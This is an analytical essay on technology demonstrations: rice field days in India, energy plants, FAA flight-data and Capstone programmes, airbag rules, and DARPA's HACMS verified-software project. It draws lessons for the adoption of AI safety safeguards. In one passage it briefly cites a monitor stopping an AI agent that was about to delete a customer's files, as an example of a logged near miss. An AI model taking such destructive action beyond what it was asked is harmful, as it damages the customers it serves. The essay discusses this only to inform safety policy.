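A host's refusal to share the cost is a misleading signal when the problem exists because the host does not care about it. Schools that had neglected disadvantaged pupils were unlikely to contribute their own money to a project for them, and a strict cost-sharing rule would have given them an excuse to do nothing. The Office of Technology Assessment would drop the rule only for goals of significant national importance, and only if the possible gains outweighed the higher chance of failure. Safeguards against catastrophic misuse of AI could qualify, because a developer would bear only a small part of the loss.

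Investors can also have good reasons not to fund a demonstration. According to the IEA, energy demonstrations usually lose money on their own, although they make later plants less risky for other investors. An essay collection from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates the shortage of private funding for such projects and the companies behind them at $100–200 billion. It attributes the gap mainly to investors' rational judgement that the risk is too great for the return.

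### Field days for a new rice

The RAND studies compared projects that differed in many ways. *Farmer Field Days and Demonstrator Selection for Increasing Technology Adoption* (Emerick and Dar, 2021) isolated one part of a demonstration by assigning it at random. It studied Swarna-Sub1, a type of rice that can survive up to two weeks of flooding but is otherwise much like Swarna, which 74% of the farmers surveyed already grew. Like a safety technique, the new rice is useful mainly when something goes wrong, although it also leads farmers to invest more in their crops.

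In May 2014 the researchers delivered 25 kilograms of seed to each of 100 flood-prone villages in Odisha, India, and a handful of farmers in each village agreed to try it. Shortly before the harvest, a non-profit organisation held two-hour field days in 50 of the villages, picked at random. Its staff described the rice, the farmers who had planted it talked about their experience and, where possible, everyone looked at the crop. The following May, sales teams went door to door offering the seed at about the market price.

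In villages that had a field day, 42% of farmers bought the seed, compared with 30% in villages without one. In an average village of 69 rice-growing households, that means 8.4 more adopters. Each could expect to gain about $31 in the first season, for a total of $261. The field day cost $230, including $30 for the farmers' time, so the benefit after one season was 1.14 times the cost.

All 100 villages had farmers growing the new rice, so the experiment measures the effect of the field days, not of the trial plots. It suggests that letting people see a technique in use is more persuasive when they are also brought together to discuss it. Publicity alone does not explain the effect, because almost 80% of farmers in the villages without field days had already heard of Swarna-Sub1. Field days also made the original growers, who already knew about the rice, 12 percentage points more likely to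 plant it the next year. Emerick and Dar could not establish what had changed people's minds, but it may have been hearing from an outside organisation or from other farmers. RAND may therefore have been right that information reached potential adopters, but information alone may not persuade them.

The researchers also varied who chose the first growers. Local politicians tended to favour themselves, their families and their friends, whereas public meetings did not, but adoption was about the same either way. This suggests that the choice of host within a village matters little, but it isn't evidence about hosts that differ from the intended adopters as much as a university campus differs from a city.

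Supply made a much larger difference. When surveyors visited all the rice-growing households that summer, only 14% were growing Swarna-Sub1, whereas 36% of farmers had bought it when a seller came to the door. Most farmers did not know where else to get it. Across whole villages, field days raised adoption by 6 percentage points, from about 10%. The first season's benefits covered only 58% of the cost of a field day, which would take about 1.7 years to pay for itself. As in Scottsdale, a demonstration achieved less because people who liked the innovation could not easily buy it.

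Field days have been less successful elsewhere. In Malawi they had no effect on the use of methods to improve soil fertility. In Kenya the estimated effect on adoption of soil treatments was large but not statistically significant, and the events were not cost-effective. Emerick and Dar suggest that one new seed is easier for farmers to learn about than a complicated set of practices or a product whose benefits vary from farm to farm. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that schools, too, rarely copied complicated projects from one another, because each had to adapt them to its own staff and pupils. AI developers may likewise learn more from a demonstration of a single filter than from a demonstration of a new way to organise safety testing.

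### Building up to full size in energy

*The valley of death, the technology pork barrel, and public support* (Nemet, Zipperer and Kraus, 2018) reviews 511 large demonstrations in nine areas, including wind power, nuclear power, steel, cement and carbon capture. The "valley of death" is the stage between a pilot plant and a commercial one, where promising technologies often run out of money. Nemet's 2023 presentation, *Public support for low-carbon demonstrations*, gives four reasons companies hold back at this stage: they need a lot of capital, the technology may fail, demand is uncertain and much of the benefit goes to others.

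The review only partly supports RAND's warning about heavy public funding. The government's share varied even between projects using the same technology, so funders had no standard split to copy. Third Way, a US think tank, reads the review as showing that public funding was often essential. These findings fit RAND's if a project needs some public money but becomes suspect when the government pays for almost everything.

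The energy evidence is more consistent with RAND on size. Nemet recommends many demonstrations, each larger than the last, with enough time between them for engineers to learn from the results. A follow-up study of carbon capture projects found that each additional million tonnes of carbon dioxide a plant was designed to capture per year raised its risk of cancellation or suspension by nearly 50%. If the increase compounds, a plant with three million tonnes more capacity faces more than three times the risk. An AI developer can scale up much more cheaply, by applying a filter to 1% of its traffic, then 10%, then all of it.

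Changes in the market can also end a project that works. Nemet cites the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation and carbon capture plants whose income depended on Europe's unstable carbon price, and recommends projects that would pay off under a range of market conditions. For AI safeguards, this suggests demonstrating techniques that a company would still want if a proposed law failed to pass.

### When demonstrations become political spending

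Critics argue that governments are bad at choosing demonstrations and worse at ending them. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Linda Cohen and Roger Noll argued that political institutions bias research programmes in predictable ways, which makes government projects "susceptible to performance underruns and cost overruns" (quoted in Nemet). "Pork barrel" is American slang for public spending that politicians use to win local support. A plant that fails technically may survive because it provides jobs.

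The Office of Technology Assessment had already described some of the incentives. A demonstration lets politicians respond to a problem at modest cost and offers a convenient compromise between those who want a large programme and those who want none. It also lets a research agency show that its work is useful. An official who cancels a failing project may get the blame for the failure, whereas a manager in a private company might earn credit for stopping in time. The Clinch River reactor, for example, was hard to stop because others could overturn even the president's decisions about it.

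More recent experience is somewhat better. *Across the "Second Valley of Death"* (Hart, 2017) assessed the Obama administration's energy demonstration projects. ITIF, which published the study, concluded that the pork-barrel problem was "not inevitable" but remained a real possibility for large projects. It urged officials to end unsuccessful projects, avoid scaling up unproven technologies too fast and be realistic about future markets. The Obama administration had a mixed record on the last two. Hart still wanted the United States to maintain a strong and varied set of demonstrations.

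Nemet replies to the critics that governments may have to pick projects, because companies will not pay for large demonstrations that mostly benefit others. A speaker at an event described by ITIF (2017) proposed leaving more of the choice to the market through reverse auctions, in which companies compete to ask for the least public support. This would favour bidders that wanted the technology enough to pay for it, but it could also favour those that had most underestimated the cost. That danger is serious because early estimates for pioneer plants averaged about half of the final cost.

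The pork-barrel problem may be milder for AI safeguards. A project to integrate a filter employs a small team of engineers, so few voters would lose their jobs if it ended. Political convenience could still distort such a project, for example if officials kept funding a trial to show they were doing something about AI, or if a company took part mainly for publicity.

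## Three demonstrations of safety equipment: flight data, cockpit displays and airbags

US transport officials have planned demonstrations of three safety technologies: recorders that let airlines study routine flights, cockpit displays for small aircraft in Alaska, and car airbags. The first two went ahead, but a new government cancelled the third before it began. In each case the technology was already well developed, which RAND had found to be typical of successful projects, so most of the obstacles were not technical.

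### Learning from uneventful flights

An airliner's "black box" keeps roughly the last 25 hours of flight data so investigators can work out the cause of a crash. Airlines can also study recordings of ordinary flights and correct a problem before it causes an accident, a practice known in the United States as flight operational quality assurance. A second recorder can store hundreds of measurements, such as height, speed and throttle setting, on a removable disk. A computer on the ground then checks each flight for 40 to 80 kinds of event, such as descending too fast on the approach to a runway. Staff investigate flights that exceeded the airline's limits, look for patterns and propose changes to training, procedures or equipment.

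The practice began in Europe and Asia. By 1997 about 33 foreign airlines used it but only four American ones did, according to *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by the GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had started a three-year, $5.5 million demonstration in July 1995 to help airlines set up programmes and to measure the costs and benefits.

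The FAA bought recorders for 15 Boeing 737s at each of three airlines: United, US Airways and Continental. It also bought US Airways and Continental a system for analysing the recordings, and extra software for United, which already had a system. The airlines paid to certify, install and maintain the equipment, and for the staff who ran the programme. Each airline also needed an agreement with its pilots' union. Alaska Airlines had begun a programme with equipment from another FAA project, but it received nothing from the demonstration until it reached such an agreement in April 1998, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Aviation Safety* (1998), an updated edition of the congressional report.

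An FAA contractor estimated what a programme would cost and save each year for fleets of different sizes.

| Estimated dollars a year | 15 aircraft | 50 aircraft | 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment, spread over five years | 98,500 | 259,000 | 492,000 |
| Staff | 385,000 | 500,000 | 775,000 |
| Savings on fuel and engines | 445,800 | 1,486,000 | 2,972,000 |
| Savings from fewer accidents | 49,500 | 165,000 | 330,000 |
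| Net saving | 11,800 | 892,000 | 2,035,000 |

A programme with 15 aircraft, the number the FAA equipped at each airline, would barely cover its costs, because even a small programme needs managers and analysts. By these figures, equipment for 50 aircraft would pay for itself in a little over 13 months, but equipment for 15 would take about four and a half years. Few of the factories in the energy-audit study would have accepted such a long payback period. An airline that looked only at the accounts of its trial fleet would have underestimated the value of a full programme.

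Safety provided only a tenth of the estimated savings. The contractor assumed that airlines lost two aircraft per million departures, at $150 million each, which comes to $300 per departure. It assumed the programme would reduce this loss by 1%. A 50-aircraft programme would have needed a reduction of about 4.6% to cover its cost through safety alone. Most of the estimated savings came from a 1% cut in engine maintenance, a figure based on discussions with one participating airline. Without that cut, the 50-aircraft programme would have lost $108,000 a year. GAO could not verify the figures because the contractor had not finished its study, though the demonstration's manager said in August 1998 that the continuing work generally supported them.

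The recordings revealed problems that airlines could fix. FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2000), a proposed regulation, reports that aircraft approaching major US cities were descending too fast much more often than anyone had realised. The FAA changed the approach procedure at one airport as a result. Pilots also had more trouble with visual approaches than with instrument approaches, although training had concentrated on instruments. One airline changed its refresher courses and then measured an improvement in its pilots' visual approaches. In another case, an engine kept overheating because the automatic throttle did not meet the manufacturer's specification. The airline adjusted its take-off settings and had to remove fewer engines for repair.

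These before-and-after comparisons had no control group, so they cannot show how many accidents the programmes prevented. But they gave other airlines specific faults to look for in their own fleets.

### Pilots' fear of their own data

Despite these results, no other US airline had started a programme in 1998 as of August, although several were ready to. Airline officials and pilots' representatives all told GAO that the main obstacle was the lack of protection for the data. The FAA might use a recording to penalise a pilot or an airline, and managers might use it to discipline pilots. Journalists might obtain any data that the government held. Lawyers could demand the airline's own copies after a crash, so an airline that collected more data to find problems would also create more evidence that could be used against it.

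Like the football cutters in Sialkot, the pilots stood to lose from a tool that benefited their employer, but the pilots had unions that could negotiate terms. Under the usual agreement, the airline promised not to use the data to punish crew members and removed identifying details, generally within seven days. The largest pilots' union then became a strong supporter. One of its officials told the Flight Safety Foundation that pilots had sometimes lacked evidence for their safety complaints, and that recordings could show, for instance, how air traffic control had caused an unstable approach. The union wanted its members directly involved in collecting and analysing the data.

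Airlines and unions could not settle the other fears between themselves. In February 1995 the head of the FAA had promised in a letter not to use data from these programmes for enforcement. The promise covered only data collected for the programmes, so the FAA could still act on other evidence, including data from the recorders that the law already required. Airlines and pilots wanted a regulation, which a later head of the agency could not withdraw as easily. The FAA's lawyers replied that the agency had no power to ignore data showing that an aircraft was unsafe or a pilot unqualified. Pilots pointed out that an existing rule banned the use of cockpit voice recordings for enforcement, without exceptions.

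For the time being, airlines dealt with the risk of disclosure by keeping the data in their own offices, where FAA staff viewed overall trends but took no data away. In 1996 Congress barred the FAA from releasing safety information that companies had volunteered if disclosure would discourage them from providing more. The House committee argued in its report that the public would lose nothing, since it did not receive the data anyway.

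Lawsuits were harder to deal with. In two recent cases, airlines had asked federal courts to keep similar voluntary safety records from the people suing them. Both courts rejected the argument that a company's self-criticism should be privileged. One limited how the plaintiffs could use the documents, and the other created a qualified privilege for a safety programme that American Airlines ran in partnership with the FAA. It was uncertain whether other courts would protect flight data in similar ways. The FAA said it could resolve neither the liability problem nor the fear of punishment by employers.

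In December 1995, the industry asked for a binding rule against enforcement. The FAA proposed one in July 2000, three months after Congress ordered it to, and adopted it in October 2001. The final rule, FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), bars the agency from using data from an approved programme against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. This protection was broader than the one proposed, which would have let the FAA use an airline's aggregate data to deal with problems such as a lack of qualifications. A separate regulation, FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), set up the procedure for keeping such data from the public, and a June 2003 notice, FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program (FOQA)* (2003), applied that procedure to flight data.

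The demonstration was meant to last three years, but more than six and a half years passed between the FAA's letter and the binding rule. The practice later became normal at large US airlines without a mandate. A national system for pooling flight data and safety reports, founded in 2007, grew to include airlines that operate the great majority of US commercial flights. Other countries made the practice compulsory. Since 2005, the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, have required operators of larger airliners to analyse their flight data.

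It is hard to say how much of the American growth was due to the protections, because several airlines were preparing programmes before the rule existed, and recorders and computers became cheaper. But everyone involved named the same obstacle, and better figures from the demonstration could not remove it.

AI developers create similar evidence when they record near misses, such as a monitor stopping an agent that was about to delete a customer's files. A regulator could promise not to punish a company based on logs it volunteered, while keeping the right to act on evidence from other sources. The aviation precedent suggests that companies would want that promise written into a regulation, and that it would not protect them from lawsuits.

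### Capstone's cockpit displays

Aircraft are the main form of transport for 82% of Alaska's communities, according to FLYING's *Duffy Calls Alaska Aircraft Accident Rate ‘Unacceptable’*. Many flights are in small planes that fly low, in poor weather and beyond radar coverage. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended that the state use satellite navigation to make low-level flying safer. The FAA responded with the Capstone programme.

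From 1999 the FAA paid to equip about 200 aircraft, mainly commuter planes, air taxis and cargo planes. Each received a satellite navigation receiver and a screen that showed the plane's position on a terrain map. A radio link known as ADS-B broadcast that position to controllers and other equipped aircraft, and could also send traffic and weather information to the screen. Pilots' groups, airlines, equipment makers and the University of Alaska Anchorage took part. The programme's manager, John Hallinan, told AVweb, an aviation news site, that the FAA wanted to leave operators with something of real benefit.

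The best-known result is that aircraft with the equipment had an accident rate about 40% lower than similar aircraft without it. The FAA had not assigned the equipment at random, so the two groups may have differed in their routes, pilots or management. There were also few accidents to compare, with seven in equipped aircraft and 12 in unequipped aircraft in 2001, according to AVweb's *More Safety In The Skies*. If the two groups had flown equally often and the equipment had made no difference, a gap at least that large would have appeared by chance in more than a third of years. The university's interim report for that period was inconclusive about safety, though it recommended continuing the programme.

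Flying was also becoming safer across Alaska. AVweb's *Safest Year In Two Decades For Alaska* reports that the state's accidents fell from 173 in 1995 to 100 in the best year, a drop of 42%. Comparing the best year with the worst exaggerates the trend, but an FAA spokesman said accidents had been falling for five years. Capstone cannot explain most of the drop, because even if the equipment reduced the accident rate by 40%, it prevented about five accidents among equipped aircraft in 2001, while the statewide total fell by 73.

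Medallion, another programme running at the same time, rewarded air carriers with lower insurance premiums for completing safety programmes. If the companies that joined Medallion also tended to have Capstone equipment, some of the equipment's apparent benefit in a simple comparison would be due to better management. The FAA could have separated the two effects by equipping a randomly chosen half of each company's eligible aircraft first and the rest a year or two later. With so few accidents, even that would probably have needed several years of data.

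Some pilots did not use the equipment. The university found that they needed more training, and recommended expanding the coverage of ground weather stations and requiring operators to give the FAA more feedback. Terrain warnings can be a nuisance to pilots who fly close to the ground every day. In 2016 an air taxi hit a mountain near Togiak, in south-west Alaska, killing all three people on board. The safety board concluded that the airline's practice of letting crews switch off terrain alerts had contributed to the accident. The aircraft's warning system was not part of the Capstone trial, but the accident suggests why counting installations can overstate how well the equipment protects people.

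Capstone also revealed little about whether owners would pay to buy or maintain the equipment, because they had received it free. When the first-generation equipment became outdated, the FAA kept a promise to upgrade the test aircraft, Moore reports in *FreeFlight lands $7 million FAA contract for ADS-B equipment*. It paid for new equipment for up to 600 planes, which came to about $11,700 per plane if all 600 took part. This was fair to owners who had helped test the technology, but it again left open whether they would buy it themselves.

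In 2010 the FAA issued a rule requiring aircraft to broadcast their position from January 2020 in most of the airspace where they already had to carry a transponder that reports their altitude. Capstone had helped refine the technology and tested it in difficult conditions. The rule covers only the transmitter, which mainly helps controllers and other aircraft. Owners still decide whether to install the receiver and screen that show a pilot nearby traffic and weather, and much low-level flying in rural Alaska takes place outside the airspace the rule covers.

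Capstone did not bring Alaska's accident rate close to the national average. Between 2008 and 2017 the rate was still about 2.35 times that of the rest of the country, according to FLYING. This does not show that the programme failed, because the state's weather, terrain and short runways would make flying there more dangerous even if every aircraft had the best equipment.

### Coleman's plan for half a million cars

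By the late 1960s new American cars had seat belts, but most people did not wear them. Regulators therefore wanted "passive restraints", which protect people without their having to do anything. The two main types were airbags and belts that fasten automatically. The US Supreme Court described the history of the rules in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983).

In 1972 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install passive restraints in the front seats of all new cars from August 1975. Until then they could instead install ordinary belts with an interlock, which stopped the car from starting unless the belts were fastened. Most chose the interlock, and drivers hated it so much that in 1974 Congress banned regulators from requiring it. Congress also gave itself the power to veto future rules of this kind.

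The Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, reconsidered the passive restraint rule in 1976. He found the technology feasible and affordable but expected the public to resist it, as it had resisted the interlock. General Motors had offered airbags as an option on some of its large cars from 1974 to 1976 and sold only about 10,000. On 6 December 1976 Coleman suspended the requirement and proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars to prepare the public for a possible mandate. The following month, just before leaving office, he reached agreements with four carmakers to build the cars over two model years.

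Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, decided within months that the demonstration was unnecessary. In 1977 he ordered carmakers to phase in passive restraints, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year and reaching all cars by 1984. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts, and the department expected about 60% of new cars to have airbags.

By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, but owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them undone. A new administration, worried about the industry's finances, concluded that the rule might achieve little at a cost of about $1 billion and withdrew it. In its 1983 ruling, the Supreme Court described the industry's long campaign as "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". It found that the department had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had not considered requiring airbags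 instead.

This episode shows how much the wording of a rule can matter. Carmakers would have complied with the 1977 rule by fitting something that most owners could disable. Similarly, an AI developer required only to have some safeguard against misuse might install the cheapest filter that satisfies an inspector.

### Trust or delay?

Coleman had a reasonable case for the demonstration. The interlock had shown that angry drivers could persuade Congress to overturn a safety rule, and an airbag mandate that Congress vetoed would have saved nobody. If half a million owners had told their neighbours about airbags, a veto might have been less likely. The demonstration would also have required the carmakers to build production lines, train mechanics and find out what airbags really cost.

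The project was also large enough to detect a big effect. In 1977 the department estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. With roughly 110 million cars on the road, that implies about 55 fewer deaths a year among 500,000 cars, which would otherwise have had perhaps 120. Researchers could have detected that difference within a year or two of the cars reaching the road, but would have needed longer if the true effect was smaller, as it may well have been. The government estimated that frontal airbags saved about 2,800 lives in 2017, although by then most people wore seat belts and had less to gain from an airbag.

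Rare harms would have been harder to find. In the 1990s, inflating airbags killed more than 100 people, many of them children, in crashes they would probably have survived otherwise. These deaths were so rare relative to the number of airbags that the problem might not have shown up in half a million cars.

The argument that the plan would mainly have caused delay starts from Coleman's own findings. The department already believed that the technology worked, so by its own estimates each year of waiting would do serious harm. Carmakers had agreed to build some cars, but the government had no obligation to act if the cars did well. The results would have arrived in the early 1980s, when a new administration was withdrawing the rule that Adams had issued. That administration could have ignored a successful demonstration too, though hundreds of thousands of satisfied owners would have made this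 harder.

Adams's decision to issue a mandate in 1977 without a demonstration also failed to avoid delay, since the mandate never took effect in its original form. Coleman's plan aimed to reduce public resistance, which was a real obstacle, but it did little to reduce the carmakers' opposition. It would have been stronger if the department had first issued a mandate with a later starting date and treated the 500,000 cars as the mandate's first stage. If the demonstration had then clearly succeeded, the mandate would have continued without a further decision, and an official who wanted to cancel it would have had to explain why.

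### Fleet purchases and a gradual mandate

In the mid-1980s the federal government's purchasing agency ran a smaller demonstration by ordering 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags for official use. The order gave Ford a guaranteed sale, and daily use could reveal whether the bags went off by accident or were difficult to maintain. The fleet was too small to show whether airbags saved lives, because it would have about one death a year with or without them. A government that wanted AI developers to adopt a safeguard could likewise require it in the systems it buys, which would create demand without asking any developer to risk its whole market.

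In July 1984 the Secretary of Transportation, Elizabeth Dole, issued a new rule requiring passive restraints in 10% of each carmaker's new cars from September 1986, then 25%, 40% and finally all of them from September 1989. The requirement would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed suitable seat-belt laws in time, but they did not. Each car with a driver's airbag counted as more than one car towards the early targets, which gave companies a reason to try the more expensive technology.

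The gradual start served some of the same purposes as Coleman's demonstration. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court explained that the department had wanted a mixture of devices so that it could compare them, build public confidence and give the industry time to reduce costs. The department had avoided requiring only airbags because it feared another backlash. In 1991, after some carmakers had begun fitting airbags widely, Congress required them for both front seats in all new cars from September 1997 and in all new light trucks from September 1998.

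### Different obstacles, different remedies

| | Flight data | Capstone | Airbags |
|---|---|---|---|
| What blocked adoption | Fear of punishment, disclosure and lawsuits | Cost to small operators, and equipment still in development | Carmakers' opposition and expected public resistance |
| What the programme changed | Gave US airlines experience and cost figures, and encouraged agreements with unions | Refined the equipment and tested it in daily use | The planned demonstration never ran, but fleet purchases gave one carmaker an assured order |
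| What finished the job | Legal protections, followed by voluntary growth | A mandate, for the transmitter only | A gradual mandate, then a law requiring airbags |

Unusually, the FAA both funded the flight data trial and was one of the organisations that airlines feared, so it could remove part of the obstacle itself. It might have done so sooner by writing the regulation during the trial. Airlines then had their own reasons to continue, because the recordings could help reduce fuel use and engine repairs as well as save lives.

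Small operators in Alaska and carmakers had weaker reasons to pay. A position broadcast is most useful when other aircraft are broadcasting too, so the first owners to install the equipment get only part of the benefit. A carmaker that added an airbag in the 1970s raised the price of its car for customers who had shown little interest in airbags. Both cases resemble text watermarking, where adoption came late and a legal deadline applied to every competitor at once. About 21 years passed between the start of Capstone and its technology becoming compulsory, and nearly 21 between Coleman's decision and airbags becoming compulsory in all new cars.

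## Paying a method's makers to work inside the adopter's project

The FAA could give recorders to airlines and screens to Alaskan pilots, but some safety techniques are ways of working that a company has to learn. Often only a few specialists can teach such a technique. A funder can pay them to join the company's project, so that its engineers learn the technique by applying it to their own product.

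DARPA has used this approach to spread formal methods, in which engineers write software along with mathematical proofs that it behaves as specified. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried a looser version.

### What the funder buys

A grant lowers the cost of adopting a technique, and expert help can also make the technique more likely to work. In the earlier example, integration cost $10 million, the technique had a 0.4 probability of saving $30 million, and waiting for another firm's result was worth $6 million. A $3 million grant makes adopting now worth 0.4 × 30 − 7, or $5 million, so the company still waits. If the funder instead pays the technique's developers $3 million to do that much of the integration work, and their help raises the probability of success to 0.5, adopting now is worth 0.5 × 30 − 7, or $8 million, so the company goes ahead.

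The arrangement also leaves the company with some of the expertise that Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm needs to use outside research, but only if the company's own engineers do much of the work. If the visitors do everything, they take their knowledge with them when they leave.

The contract has to bind both the adopter and the technique's developers. If the funder pays only the developers, the adopter can lose interest without breaking a promise. Ownership is also hard to settle, because an adopter will not let outsiders work on its product if it might lose control of its code, while the funder wants other companies to benefit. One solution is for the adopter to keep its product, the developers to keep their tools and the funder to publish what the project learned.

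### A quadcopter for everyone and a helicopter for Boeing

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) aimed to make vehicles that hackers could not take over. Daigle (2017) reports in *Rockwell Collins and HACMS team to secure DARPA platforms from cyberattacks* that Rockwell Collins, an aviation electronics company, led the team working on aircraft. The software company Galois created Ivory, a programming language that rules out many common errors. The Australian research group Data61 supplied seL4, a small, mathematically verified operating-system core that controls which programs can communicate. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built tools for checking the overall design, and Boeing provided a helicopter and the engineers to work on it. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a second team worked on ground vehicles, including a military truck.

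The aircraft team worked on two machines. The first, a hobbyist's quadcopter with open-source software, was open to all the researchers. The second, the Unmanned Little Bird, is a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself, and only Boeing's engineers had access to it (Fisher, *DARPA's HACMS Program*). The researchers developed each technique on the quadcopter, and Boeing then applied it to the helicopter. Boeing therefore did not have to open its code to the other organisations, but it had to do some of the work itself.

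In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report that Boeing's engineers did all the re-engineering of the helicopter's software, with some support from the researchers. The engineers came from both Boeing's defence business and its research division, so people who build military products learned the methods too. The team released its models, software and tools as open source.

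The researchers also learned from the adopter. After the first phase, they gave the quadcopter a second computer to match the helicopter's design. They added unverified camera software, because manufacturers can rarely replace all the old code in a real product. The helicopter's flight computer needed a commercial operating system that came without proofs, so the team had to design around it.

### Attacks before and after the rewrite

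DARPA hired a red team to attack both aircraft before anyone changed them. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the attackers had six weeks and full access to the source code and documents. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. They compromised the helicopter in less than an hour, through configuration and memory faults in components from other suppliers. According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune.

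The programme then ran in three 18-month phases, each ending with another attack. In the first, the researchers wrote about 80,000 lines of new software for the quadcopter. They proved that attackers could not exploit memory errors in it, that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that it would act on every valid message it received. The new version still lacked about a fifth of the original's ability to navigate between GPS points. The red team attacked it for six weeks and failed to break in.

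In the second phase, the team used seL4 to protect critical software from the parts it lacked the resources to rewrite. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by some of the researchers, gives a simplified account of the process. Boeing first ran the helicopter's existing mission software, unchanged, inside a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let the engineers divide the software into compartments with narrow channels between them. They then rewrote the compartments that handled commands and encryption, and left the camera software in its own compartment.

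The red team had another six weeks, this time against both aircraft, and again failed to break in by radio. DARPA then gave the attackers full control of the camera compartment, as if they had already broken in. They could destroy the camera software but could not get out of the compartment or disrupt the flight. A pilot who flew the helicopter with the new software noticed no difference in how it handled.

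In February 2017 the Little Bird helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Arizona and flew itself around nearby hills while under attack from corrupted camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attack disabled some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course and the safety pilot never touched the controls. The researchers mention one safety pilot on board, while DARPA reports two.

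### What the proofs left out

DARPA funded the programme, hired the attackers and wrote much of the programme's history. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards had all managed it. The red team's verdict carries more weight because the team did not build the software, although its members attended design meetings as "friendly adversaries". In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the team described the aircraft as "resilient against most forms of attack" and said it had found no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified components. This is strong evidence that the aircraft can resist attackers with six weeks and the source code, but weaker evidence that it can resist a state that can spend years.

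The team also excluded several kinds of attack. It assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers could not physically reach the aircraft. Anyone with an authorised operator's credentials could still crash it, since a military operator may have reason to do so. An attacker could also jam the radio. The seL4 proofs did not cover timing leaks, in which the time operations take reveals information about one program to another.

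Some of the helicopter's software, including the operating system on its flight computer, had no proof. Writing code in Ivory ruled out certain errors but did not guarantee that the code did the right thing. The researchers proved theorems about individual parts and argued informally that together these made the aircraft secure.

Such gaps also mattered in CompCert, a verified compiler, which is a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Its proof assumed that one unverified section and a description of the hardware were correct, and testers found errors in both. They found none in the verified core, although every other compiler they tested had errors in the corresponding part.

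### The price of a line of proof

Fisher and colleagues collected figures on how much work verified software had taken and how fast it ran.

| Software | Size | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 | About 10% slower than an unverified rival at passing messages |
| CertiKOS, which runs virtual machines | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
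| CompCert | 42,000 lines of code and proof | 3 | Its output runs 12% slower than that of a standard compiler on a common setting |
| Quark, a web browser | 5,500 lines of code and proof | 0.5 | 24% slower |

For seL4, design and programming took two person-years and the proof took 11. Assuming an engineer costs $200,000 a year, each line cost about $40 to write and another $220 to prove correct. CertiKOS cost about $100 a line in total. The seL4 team spent nine more person-years improving its tools, which later projects could reuse.

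Before the programme, the helicopter's mission computer ran 87,000 lines of code. At seL4's rate, proving all of it correct would have taken about 96 person-years, or $19 million, and larger programs tend to be harder to verify. Boeing avoided most of that expense by isolating old software and using cheaper guarantees for much of the new code. The researchers claimed that companies could now build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing. These figures predate AI that can write proofs, so they probably overstate what the same work would cost now.

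### Why other contractors did not follow

HACMS led to further use of its methods, but verified software did not become normal practice. In the programme's last phase, the researchers studied how their methods could help other military projects, including small robots, satellites and ships' control systems. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a presentation by a Pentagon official, reports more than 20 successful transfers of DARPA's formal methods to military purchasing programmes. But it also lists four obstacles: too few experts, a belief that the methods cost too much and take too long, a lack of policy that rewards their use, and the difficulty of fitting them into existing development work.

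The shortage of experts limits the HACMS approach. A 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 formal methods specialists in the world, and each can work alongside only a few project teams at a time. Boeing could call on some of the best, but another contractor would have to find its own experts.

Most contractors also had no customer asking for proofs. Fisher and colleagues had hoped that military agencies would require proofs, so that companies would build the skills and then use them in civilian products such as pacemakers. The abstracts for a conference of seL4 microkernel users (2026) instead describe a deadlock in which companies will not invest in better tools without a market, the market will not grow until authorities require verification, and authorities will not require it until the tools improve.

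Rules can penalise a company for using the stronger method. A draft European security standard for operating systems originally left out formal verification, so a company with a verified product would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as the results of an automated search for memory errors. June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation, proposed three additions to correct this, and the drafters accepted them.

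Martin Dehnel-Wild, a former head of the UK government's formal methods team who now works for the software company Kry10, calls the remaining obstacles "largely self-inflicted". He points to over-promising, painful tools and researchers who stay in the lab when customers need support. The charge of over-promising has some merit. At a DARPA event in June 2025, the agency's deputy director announced "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era" (DARPA, *Resilient Software Systems Colloquium convenes 300+ leaders*, 2025).

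A method's presentation can affect its adoption, as can its substance. An engineer at Amazon Web Services who wanted colleagues to try one formal method called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code", and Fisher and colleagues credit the neutral name with helping it spread. Facebook's Infer tool proved only that programmers had avoided a few kinds of error, but it ran automatically, checked each change in under ten minutes and didn't require programmers to learn to write proofs.

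### The Capstone projects

HACMS had shown that formal methods could stop an attack, but programme managers also need to know how the methods would affect budgets and schedules. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes a set of projects to find out (unrelated to the FAA's Capstone programme in Alaska). DARPA and a branch of the armed forces jointly fund each project, which spends about 24 months applying formal methods to equipment already in service. The teams measure how resilient the system becomes and how much money, time and expertise the work takes. DARPA plans to turn the results into a guide for other contractors.

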